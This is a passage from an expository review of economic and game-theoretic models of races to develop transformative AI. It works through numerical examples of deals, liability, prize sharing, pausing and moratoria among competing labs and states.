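Strategies in this model depend only on where the race currently stands, so neither state can offer restraint in return for a favour and threaten to retaliate if its rival breaks the deal. Stafford and Trager (2022) allow such deals in another working paper, *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it to build weapons.

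Two states can pay for research in each period, and each discovery adds to a state's stock of basic AI knowledge. Any discovery that takes a state beyond the current frontier may be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Nobody knows in advance how much knowledge transformative AI requires. Research can also cause failures that harm both states.

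Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one piece of older knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, they race from then on. The leader is guaranteed to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but keeps gaining knowledge without doing its own research. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

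Stafford and Trager find that the size of the gap determines whether the deal works. In one example, research costs 1 per period and has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery. Each frontier discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough, which gives the winner 1 and the loser −4 in every later period. From these figures one can calculate the laggard's chance of winning if both sides race.

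| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | The laggard refuses the deal and they race |
| 2 | 24% | Both accept the deal |
| 3 | 17% | The leader refuses the deal and they race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. A laggard that is very close would rather try to win, and one that is far behind does not threaten the leader enough to make sharing knowledge worthwhile. Sharing halves what the leader earns from a piece of knowledge, from 0.9 per period when only the leader has it to 0.45 once the laggard has it too.

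A distant laggard in this example would keep racing even with no hope of reaching the breakthrough first, because basic knowledge is valuable in itself. One period of research costs it 1, plus 0.25 in expected harm from its own failures, but produces knowledge worth about 3.4 on average over the long run.

If basic knowledge is less valuable, a large gap can prevent a race, because a laggard that is far enough behind may give up without receiving anything. When failures are harmful, there are also some values of basic knowledge at which a distant laggard would race if the leader shared nothing, and the leader prefers to share just to prevent the laggard's accidents. But if basic knowledge is too valuable, no deal is possible, whatever the gap.

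Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. If the penalty for losing in the example were 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would always refuse it because it would have less to lose from a race. The Goldilocks effect appears when the stakes are high, discoveries are frequent, few of them lead to the breakthrough, and the value of basic knowledge is in a middle range.

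Paying the laggard to stop research does not always work as a substitute for sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays but shares nothing, the gap keeps growing. In races where a distant laggard would give up anyway, the leader will eventually stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would rather resume research while it still has a chance. The leader then has no reason to pay in the period before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race if the leader stops cooperating. Payments are most likely to fail when discoveries are frequent but the breakthrough is far away. In some other cases, they succeed where sharing knowledge fails.

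The deal can hold despite some secrecy. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may be tempted to cheat, since it would still receive the leader's knowledge if its own work failed. But an accident would expose it, and the research costs money, so cheating is not worthwhile if the breakthrough is distant enough or if failures are likely or damaging enough. If instead the leader can hide its discoveries, it can agree to share one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals. But if it finds nothing new for a long time, it may run out of knowledge to share, and the deal may collapse because the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

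Stafford and Trager's real-world case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a draft that banned the spread of nuclear weapons but offered other countries little in return. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the countries that objected could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967, and the final text committed members to sharing civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations, because the countries without weapons were close enough to a bomb to threaten the superpowers' position but far enough from one to value the help.

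The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons already existed, while the prize in the model is still undiscovered. Historians also disagree about whether the treaty was really a trade of this kind. Dane Swango, for example, points out that the United States was willing to share nuclear technology with some countries outside it. The evidence on the treaty's effects is also mixed. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, but one of these studies also finds that countries that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme.

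## The view that rivals race even when everyone expects to lose

A laggard may gamble because it expects to lose by waiting. Two evenly matched rivals are in a similar position if each believes the other is about to act. Both may then rush to deploy a technology that each would rather nobody deployed. On this view, even the prospect of an enormous shared disaster does not deter them.

### The value of waiting

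The argument starts from the theory of real options, which considers whether an actor should make an irreversible investment now or later. Suppose a project costs 100 and will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal probability. An actor that invests today expects a profit of 20. If it will learn the true value within a year, it does better to wait, because it will then invest only in the good case, for an expected profit of ½ × 80, or 40. A larger possible loss makes waiting more attractive.

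A rival can remove the reason to wait. If a rival is more likely than not to take the project during the year, waiting is worth less than 20 and the actor should invest now, which economists call preemption.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) studies what happens when a failed investment harms everyone. The paper's main application is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.

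### Why the disaster drops out

In Tan's model, either of two actors can deploy a technology worth V, at a cost of I. The technology is safe with probability s, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each actor suffers a harm of D, whoever deployed it. If it is safe, the actor that did not deploy gets a share f of the value, which is close to zero when the winner takes all. The expected payoffs are

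(1 − f)sV − (1 − s)D − I for the actor that deploys first

fsV − (1 − s)D for its rival.

The expected harm, (1 − s)D, is the same in both lines. It therefore cancels when an actor compares going first with going second, and going first is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2f)s).

Suppose I is 10, s is one half, f is zero, and V and D are both 100. The first actor's expected payoff is −10 and its rival's is −50, so going first is worth 40. If D doubles, the expected payoffs fall to −60 and −100, and going first is still worth 40.

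Both actors would get 0 if nobody deployed. Tan's "suicide region" is the set of values of V at which an actor expects a loss from deploying but would still rather deploy than let its rival do so. The region ends where the first actor's expected payoff reaches zero, at V = (I + (1 − s)D)/((1 − f)s). Tan does not estimate any of these quantities, so the following figures only illustrate the formulas.

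| Harm to each actor (D) | Going first beats going second if V exceeds | The first actor expects a profit if V exceeds | The two actors together expect a profit if V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| 200 | 20 | 220 | 420 |

The region widens as the disaster grows worse because only its upper edge moves. A worse disaster turns more deployments into expected losses, but in this model it doesn't make actors deploy any sooner. The last column is higher still because the first actor ignores the harm to its rival.

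Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not attack can expect to survive. Only the attacker's payoff includes the expected harm from a failed first strike, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive. With the same numbers, a state would attack only if V exceeded 120 when D is 100, and 220 when D is 200.

### Why smaller accidents may not deter

Tan doubts that a serious but survivable accident, often called a warning shot, would persuade rivals to slow down, as some people hope. If an AI system cut the power to hospitals, for example, rivals might conclude that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect the comparison between going first and going second.

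An accident could even speed up the race if each actor thinks its own project is safer than its rival's. Going first then has the further benefit of keeping the more dangerous project from being deployed. With f at zero, the total advantage of going first is

sV − I + D(s − s′)

where s′ is the probability that the rival's technology is safe. In the example, an actor that puts its own chance of safety at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent gains an extra 10 from going first when D is 100, and an extra 20 when D is 200. The actors that fear the disaster most therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Both can reason this way at once, although they cannot both be right about whose project is safer.

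But an accident may also teach actors that the technology is less likely to work safely. This lowers their estimate of s, which does not cancel. If both actors cut their estimate from 50 to 25 percent, the advantage of going first drops from 40 to 15, and at 10 percent it vanishes. An accident could therefore deter deployment by showing that the prize is harder to win, even if the size of the disaster has no effect.

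### What the cancellation depends on

The disaster cancels out only if the danger is the same whichever actor deploys. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that takes more care makes its own victory safer. A worse disaster then reduces risk-taking because it lowers enmity. With Tan's payoffs and f at zero, enmity as defined earlier is V/(V + D), which falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as D rises from 100 to 900.

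The danger also has to stay the same over time. Tan compares going first with going second at a single date, which leaves out the value of waiting for more safety research. Suppose an actor expects that if it holds back, its rival will deploy a year later, when the chance of safety has risen from 50 to 60 percent. The formula for the advantage of going first still applies, with s′ now greater than s, and gives 40 − 0.1D, so the actor should wait if D is above 400. The prospect of a large enough disaster deters it after all, provided that its rival will use the extra time to make the technology safer.

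Finally, each actor must expect the other to deploy. If D is 100 and the rival would never deploy, deploying would lower an actor's payoff from 0 to −10. Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the benefit of moving first. Tan replies that this model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas actors already in a race assume their rivals will keep racing.

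That expectation makes some sense if V keeps growing. Once V passes 120, the first actor expects a profit, so each actor may expect the other to deploy around then. Each would rather deploy slightly earlier than be second, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier date, back to when V is only 20. At that point both expect −50, and going first has no advantage. This reasoning fails if actors can see each other hold back and respond in kind, as the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can.

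### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Tan's model treats deployment as a single decision, but firms also decide every day how to divide staff and computers between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

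In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says firms don't stop "because other firms are racing." A firm that left would still suffer if a rival caused a disaster, but it would give up its chance of winning. The article adds that this may be why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each firm to race.

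The following example produces the same pattern as the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, though the two models differ. Each of n firms puts a fraction a of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. It makes the discovery at rate Ra, where R measures its resources, and a disaster then follows with probability a. A safe discovery gives the winner 1 and the others 0, while a disaster gives every firm −1.

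A firm's own discovery is worth (1 − a) − a, or 1 − 2a, to it on average. Its expected winnings per unit of time are therefore Ra(1 − 2a), and a small increase in a raises them at the rate R(1 − 4a). The increase also makes the race more likely to end now, at the cost of whatever the firm expected from continuing. If U is its expected payoff from the race, the firm's best choice satisfies

1 − 4a = U, or a = (1 − U)/4.

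A firm that expects to do well from the race has more to protect than one that expects a loss, so it takes more care not to end the race badly.

When somebody makes the discovery, each firm gets (1 − a)/n − a on average. This is zero if a is one quarter and n is 3, so the critical number of firms is three. More generally, if each firm loses D times the prize in a disaster, the critical number is 2 + 1/D. It is 12 if each firm loses a tenth of the prize, and 2.1 if each loses ten times the prize.

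Suppose that the whole industry would have an arrival rate of 0.6 a year if it spent everything on speed, and that firms discount the future at 5 percent a year.

| Firms sharing the same resources | Share spent on speed (also the risk of disaster) | Average wait for the discovery | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 12.2 years | 0.45 |
| 2 | 22% | 7.6 years | 0.12 |
| 3 | 25% | 6.7 years | 0 |
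| 6 | 28% | 5.9 years | −0.12 |

### Why extra resources can help or harm

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

In the example, the race ends sooner when firms have more resources, so they discount its outcome less. Firms that expect to gain from the race then take more care, because it is more valuable to them, while firms that expect to lose from it take less, because it is worse for them. If each firm's resources increase tenfold, the risk falls from 22 to 20 percent with two firms, stays at 25 percent with three, and rises from 28 to 29 percent with six.

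These changes in risk are small compared with the change in speed, since two firms now make the discovery in less than a year on average instead of 7.6 years. The result also relies on the example's assumption that danger depends only on the share of resources spent on safety. If the absolute amount mattered, extra resources could make even a crowded race safer.

### When more rivals make the race safer

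In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, additional rivals reduce the danger. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions make the player's technology stronger, but a catastrophe strikes everyone if any player passes an unknown limit. The risk therefore depends only on the player who loosens the restrictions most. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and those with stronger technology are more likely to win.

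Nobody gains from being more careful than the most reckless player, since this would weaken its technology without lowering the risk. All the players therefore choose the same level of restriction. When the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the probability of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / (1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv))

where N is the number of players, α is the decisiveness of the competition, and v is the value of winning to the player that wants it most, on a scale where a catastrophe costs 1. With v at only 0.1 and α at 3, the probability is 7 percent for two players and 4 percent for five. If α is 30, these figures rise to 42 and 32 percent. Players can thus run a very high risk for a prize they value at a tenth of their survival.

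Extra rivals have opposite effects in the two models because the models differ in who can cause the disaster. With N equal competitors, a small increase in speed or strength raises a competitor's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², which falls as N grows. In Polborn's model, the added danger to a player that goes further than the others does not depend on N, so extra rivals make recklessness less worthwhile. In the resource example, a firm's haste causes harm only if that firm makes the discovery, which happens one time in N. The expected harm from haste therefore falls faster than the benefit as N grows, and extra rivals make firms hastier, as they usually do in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

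### Making the first actor liable

The harm from a disaster cancels out in Tan's model because it falls equally on both actors, so one remedy is to add a penalty for whoever deploys. Because nobody could collect damages after an existential disaster, Tan proposes that actors hand over collateral before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

Tan calculates that the collateral must equal 2D, the combined harm to both actors, to delay deployment until the two together expect to gain. In the example where D is 100, collateral of 200 raises the deployment threshold from 20 to 220. A smaller collateral also helps, since 50 raises the threshold to 70.

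In Tan's formula, an actor loses the collateral only if the technology turns out to be unsafe. If an actor always lost it for deploying without a certificate, as in the proposal, collateral of 100 would be enough in the example. Even so, no company or state could post a sum comparable to the cost of a global catastrophe. Tan considers the remedy most useful against severe but survivable accidents and acknowledges that an actor might treat the lost collateral as a fair price for total dominance. The remedy also needs a regulator that both actors must obey and a certificate that measures safety reliably.

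Firms have commercial reasons to prevent many kinds of accidents, because a safer product is usually a better one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should encourage this kind of safety work, but that AI companies neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks. It cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

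### Sharing the prize

The other way to change the comparison is to give the loser part of the prize. In Tan's model, this works well only when the share is close to half. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 10 percent of the prize raises the deployment threshold only from 20 to 25. A 40 percent share raises it to 100, and about 45.5 percent raises it to 220. At half or more, neither actor wants to deploy first, because the other would receive at least as much without bearing the cost of deployment.

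In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the winner donates to good causes, while in Tan's version it pays the rival directly. Both schemes depend on the winner keeping its promise. This is a serious difficulty in Tan's setting, where the race is so intense because the winner is expected to dominate everyone else, including anyone who might try to make it pay.

Tan suggests combining prize-sharing with monitoring. An actor that can verify that its rival is years from deployment has time for safety work. But near the end of the race, a laggard may learn through monitoring that it is about to lose, and may then deploy an unsafe system. A guaranteed share of the prize would give it less reason to do so.

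Gan provides a way to compare the two remedies. The calculation takes its main figures from a scenario in which three racing labs have a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, so the results are not forecasts. In it, a racing lab accepts delaying another month only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, of which competition for the prize accounts for 0.075. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025.

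| Change to the race in Gan's model | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger that its own research adds | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 12% |
| Both (a common rule) | 6% |

The second row resembles full liability and the third resembles equal sharing of the prize. Each remedy removes more than half the risk, though sharing removes more here. Gan also finds that requiring every lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the risk only to 54 percent, because the labs respond by racing faster. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to slow the race. Six AI and chip companies signed the accord in September 2026. It provides for safety audits but lets the labs choose their speed.

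### Fewer firms or a cautious public project

Merging firms lowers the risk in the resource example, from 28 percent with six firms to 22 percent with two. In Gan's scenario, reducing the number of labs from three to two lowers it from 75 to 53 percent. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress. The order matters because extra resources increase the risk while there are still too many firms.

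Consolidation has to include every serious competitor, which is difficult when some of them are in other countries. It could also backfire if the danger comes from whichever actor is most reckless, because the danger in Polborn's model is greatest with two players, as long as they value winning no more than survival.

Firms can also try to slow the race by committing to more safety work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In the resource example with three firms, however, only a small commitment benefits the firm that makes it. A firm that commits to spending 22 percent on speed instead of 25 gains slightly, because the others become a little more careful. If it commits to 10 percent, the others cut their own share only to 23 percent, and the careful firm ends up worse off than before. In Gan's model, rivals may even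 speed up if the prize is small compared with what every lab stands to lose in a catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a government project that puts safety before speed. Such a project may win the race, and it may also make private firms more careful. The second effect depends on whether firms would rather see the project win than continue the race.

Suppose that a public project with an arrival rate of 0.05 a year and a 5 percent risk of disaster joins the resource example, and that private firms get nothing if it wins safely. Its victory would then be worth −0.05 to each firm. Six competing firms expect −0.12 from their race, so they welcome the project and become slightly more careful. Two firms expect 0.12, so they would be worse off if the project won, and they raise their spending on speed from 22 to 23 percent. The total risk still falls in both cases, from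 28 to 22 percent with six firms and from 22 to 18 percent with two, because the public project sometimes wins. To reduce risk in this way, the project has to be fast enough to have a real chance of winning while remaining cautious.

### An intermediary that charges for cooperation

Most of these remedies need an authority that can compel the actors. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary alternative based on Tan's model. An intermediary would help laboratories share computing power, data and technical discoveries. Because this sharing would speed up the race, the intermediary would charge a fee equal to the expected damage from the acceleration (a Pigouvian tax). The money would pay for AI safety research, which would raise s.

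Laboratories would use the intermediary only if its fee were lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging one themselves. They would also need to value future deals enough not to bypass the intermediary once they had found a partner. Kapelko expects large laboratories to meet these conditions easily. But the fee rises in proportion to D. For two laboratories whose projects are each worth V, Kapelko's formulas imply that a deal is worthwhile only if V exceeds a fixed multiple of D, whatever the deal's size. They would therefore refuse to take part if the potential disaster were bad enough, which is when the research money would be most useful.

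The safety research would also have to succeed almost completely. Kapelko shows that the suicide region disappears only when the expected harm, (1 − s)D, is at most fI/(1 − 2f). If the loser gets 10 percent of the prize in Tan's example, s has to rise from 50 percent to almost 99 percent. In a strict winner-take-all race, where f is zero, the region persists as long as any danger remains, so the scheme can eliminate it only if the loser gets part of the prize.

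Its greatest weakness is that research meant to improve safety may also make AI more capable. Kapelko proves that above a certain level of this leakage, the safety fund cannot win its race against advancing capabilities, and arranging more deals does not help. The intermediary would have to measure how much each project advances capabilities and reject those that advance them too much. Government programmes could also ignore the intermediary, and export controls already prohibit many of the deals it might arrange between countries.

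## The view that fear of a shared disaster can make rivals stop

Tan's actors gain nothing by holding back, because each expects the other to deploy anyway. In two 2026 papers, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can see when a rival holds back and can respond. Fear of a disaster that would hit both firms can then end the race, and the race can end sooner if the technology is more dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with remarks from January 2026, when the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh examine when firms would stop without such an agreement.

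### When a firm gains by stopping

Two firms advance at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. Each earns profits throughout, which rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While at least one firm is still advancing, a disaster can strike at a rate that depends only on the frontier, which is the progress of the leading firm. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If both firms stop before a disaster, the risk ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

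Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue a little longer. Continuing raises all its future profits by some percentage but also puts all of them at risk, so it should continue only while the proportional growth in its profit exceeds the disaster rate. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, the frontier never passes a ceiling, the point where this growth rate, for two firms that are level, falls to the disaster rate. There is also a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress.

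For example, let a firm with progress t earn a share

e^(κt) / (e^(κt) + e^(κu))

of a fixed total profit when its rival's progress is u. The firm's profit then grows at a rate of κ times its rival's share. Let κ be 0.4 and the disaster rate 0.02t, and measure progress in years of work. Two level firms have half the profit each, so the growth rate is 0.2, and the disaster rate reaches 0.2 at t = 10. Against a rival with no progress, the growth rate is 0.4/(e^(0.4t) + 1), which meets the disaster rate at about 3.7. The frontier therefore ends somewhere between 3.7 and 10. The chance of a disaster along the way is 13 percent at the floor and 63 percent at the ceiling.

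If both firms reach 10 and one of them stops, the other will stop too. If it continued alone, its profit would grow by less than 20 percent a year, because its rival's remaining share would be shrinking, while the disaster rate would be above 20 percent and rising. Each firm therefore knows that stopping at 10 ends the danger and leaves it with half the profit. Continuing is most profitable when the rival stands still, and even then the gains no longer justify the risk.

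Before the ceiling, the other firm follows only after a delay. If one firm stops at 7, its rival continues to 8 and keeps the larger share, so each would rather stop second. In one equilibrium, with a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one firm stops at 6.6 and the other at 7.7, and the chance of a disaster is 45 percent. In this example, progress only moves profit between the firms, so both would have done better never to start. Their expected profits equal 5.6 and 7.3 years of the total profit, compared with 10 each if neither had advanced.

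Doubling the disaster rate to 0.04t halves the ceiling to 5. The chance of a disaster by the ceiling falls from 63 to 39 percent, because the firms stop so much earlier.

This deterrent works because stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after development ends. A firm then continues if its profit growth exceeds a threshold, which is the increase in the disaster rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current disaster rate. Suppose each year of work raises profit by 15 percent and the disaster rate by 2 percentage points, and the discount rate is 5 percent. If the disaster rate is already 5 percent a year, the threshold is 0.02/0.10, or 20 percent, and the firm stops. If the disaster rate is 15 percent, the threshold is 10 percent, and the firm continues because it has less expected future profit to lose.

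### Slow detection and distrust

Firms may take time to notice that a rival has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example of this problem, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, its rival's progress lowers it at rate b, and the disaster rate λ is constant. Let a be 15 percent a year, b 10 percent, λ 30 percent and the discount rate r 10 percent. Since λ is greater than a, both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other stop.

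If both stop now, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of its current profit. If both race until disaster strikes, each gets 2.9 years' worth. A firm that stops alone, and whose rival never follows, gets 2. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the average time needed to notice a stop is at least

(λ − a + b) / (ra)

which is 16.7 years here. With a delay this long, a firm that stops first expects to wait too long for its rival to follow. If detection is faster, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, although each may hold out for a while in the hope that the other will stop first. Holding out gains a firm only the small lead it can build before it notices its rival's stop. Under some further conditions, Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks to zero as detection becomes faster.

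Distrust does more damage than delay. Suppose each firm thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all, and an 80 percent chance that it will race whatever happens. The formulas of Fudenberg and Koh then give these outcomes:

| Average time to notice a stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than 5.3 years | Stopping together and racing until disaster are both equilibria |
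| 1.7 to 5.3 years | Willing firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| Less than 1.7 years | Racing until disaster is no longer certain, because a firm that expected it would gain by stopping first |

Faster detection can make firms less likely to stop. If willing firms plan to stop on the same day, a firm that keeps to the plan expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6. It could instead keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped, which is worth 3.4 if noticing takes ten years on average, but 4.0 if it takes one year. A firm that can detect a stop quickly therefore does better by waiting, but if both firms wait, neither ever sees the other stop.

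When detection is quick enough, however, a firm does better to stop first than to keep racing. With an average delay of one year, stopping first is worth 3.1, compared with 2.9 for racing until disaster. If the chance that the rival is willing to stop is below about 11 percent, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if detection is instant.

### Keeping pace with safety research

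Firms that stop for good give up any benefits the technology might later offer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can instead pause and resume, choosing any speed up to a maximum at every moment. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A disaster can strike only while the frontier is above the level that safety research has reached. If firms pause above that level, the danger remains until safety research catches up.

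Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing this game. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, level firms advance together at the speed of safety research once they reach its limit. If the disaster rate is constant whenever the frontier is beyond that limit, there are three regions:

- below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not;
- from (1 − g)(a − b) to (1 − g)a, both are equilibria;
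- above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If danger grows with the distance beyond the limit, the same boundaries apply to a single number that summarises the danger along the racing path.

With a at 15 percent, b at 10 percent and safety research at half the firms' top speed, the boundaries are disaster rates of 2.5 and 7.5 percent a year. The lower boundary is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing, so both do better by racing if the disaster rate is below it. The upper boundary is the growth a leader gives up by slowing to the speed of safety research while its rival races. If the disaster rate is above that, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

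Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. When it moves at 80 percent of the firms' top speed, the boundaries fall to 1 and 3 percent. Patience never makes pacing harder, and it helps if danger grows with distance, because the greatest danger then comes later in the race.

Under the pacing strategy, a leader slows down and lets the laggard catch up. The laggard works at full speed, which costs the leader some profit but adds no danger, because the frontier does not move any faster. Once they are level, they pace together. A leader that has already gone beyond the safety limit may stop and wait, sometimes after racing a little further first. If safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races on.

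In the middle region, a leader should slow down if it expects the laggard to join in pacing after catching up, and race otherwise. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader has just reached the safety limit. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.340 if the laggard will keep racing and, on the same figures, 0.370 if it will join in pacing.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

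Companies often have stronger models in their laboratories than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between making progress and deploying it. Until deployment, the progress is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger. A firm can therefore abandon pacing and race in secret for the length of the delay. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm still has its lead.

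In the example with boundaries at 2.5 and 7.5 percent, and with a discount rate of 10 percent, one can calculate how long the delay can be before cheating pays:

| Disaster rate beyond the safety limit | Longest delay at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | None |
| 3% a year | 1.4 years |
| 5% a year | 8.1 years |
| 7.5% a year or more | Any delay |

Secrecy thus does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to justify pacing. At high disaster rates, a firm would rather pace even if it could cheat unseen. But with any delay, racing is also an equilibrium at every disaster rate, so pacing still requires the firms to expect restraint from each other.

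### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

The previous models let firms respond to each other over time. A single choice can also favour restraint, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show for two states that may develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Each state either races, which brings a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its work completely safe. If both do the same, the leader wins with probability

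P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures uncertainty. This is the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with decisiveness equal to 1/σ. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a disaster −C, so W is the winner's advantage and C the cost of disaster. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when

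C ≥ (W/0.15) · (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) · q − 1

where q is its rival's chance of winning if both pause. This is the same rule as in the worked example on cutting safety near the start, since enmity here equals W/(1 + C), which falls as C rises.

If its rival races, a state needs a stronger reason to pause, because it then gives up much of its chance of winning and still faces the danger from its rival. The condition becomes

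C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) · (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) · q − 1

For a winner-take-all race (W = 1) with σ at 0.1, the two conditions give the following minimum values of C:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Leader pauses if laggard does | Laggard pauses if leader does | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses even if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
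| 0.3 | Any | 3.9 | Any | 17.8 |

With a lead of 0.1 and C below 2.8, the laggard races whatever the leader does, and the leader races in response. Between 2.8 and 4.3, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 4.3, the leader pauses in any case and the laggard follows. With a lead of 0.3, the leader always pauses, but the laggard races if C is below 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call it subversion when the laggard races while the leader pauses. The laggard then has an 18 percent chance of winning instead of 5 percent.

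A larger lead therefore makes the leader more willing to accept a moratorium and the laggard less willing. When the states are close, more uncertainty makes a joint pause easier to sustain. With σ at 0.2, two level states can sustain one if C is at least 0.8, half the earlier figure, because a burst of speed is less likely to win the race. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers all the thresholds.

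The term "moratorium" overstates what happens in the model, because one of the two states still wins after both pause. The model shows when states would choose fully safe development over hasty development, but it doesn't address whether they would agree to have no superintelligence at all. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments now see the harm from losing control, C, as greater than they once did, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. That evidence suggests that C has risen in governments' view but doesn't provide a value for it.

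### Why the models disagree about shared danger

In Tan's model, the size of the disaster does not affect whether actors deploy, while in the models above, danger can lead them to hold back. This is partly because Tan varies how much harm a disaster does, whereas Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely it is. Tan's actors are also less willing to deploy when safe deployment is less likely. But most of the disagreement comes from three assumptions.

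The most important difference between the models is whether a rival sees a firm's restraint and responds to it. In Tan's model, a firm compares deploying with letting its rival deploy, and the expected harm is the same either way. At the ceiling in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm compares continuing with a joint stop, and only continuing carries any danger.

In the earlier example of Tan's model, where the prize and the harm are both 100, deploying first is worth −10, letting the rival deploy is worth −50, and mutual restraint is worth 0. If the rival answers restraint with restraint with probability x, holding back is worth −50(1 − x), so an actor should hold back when x is above 80 percent. If the harm doubles to 200, deploying is worth −60 and letting the rival deploy is worth −100, so the actor should hold back when x is above 40 percent. A worse disaster therefore reduces the amount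 of trust that restraint requires, and the harm cancels out of the comparison only when x is zero.

When trust is low enough, rivals race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, as they do in Tan's. Both papers find that rivals race if they expect no response from each other, but they disagree about whether to expect one. Tan is pessimistic because the first deployment ends the race, so a rival cannot respond afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's firms advance gradually, so they have time to react to each other before a disaster is likely.

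Visible stops become less useful as the prize comes closer to all or nothing. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop level each keep half the profits, so both have something to protect. The parameter κ sets how much a lead is worth. When κ is 0.4, a one-year lead brings 60 percent of the profit. When κ is 1, it brings 73 percent, and the ceiling rises from 10 to 25. The theorem still holds, but a disaster is more than 99 percent likely by that point, so the ceiling gives almost no protection.

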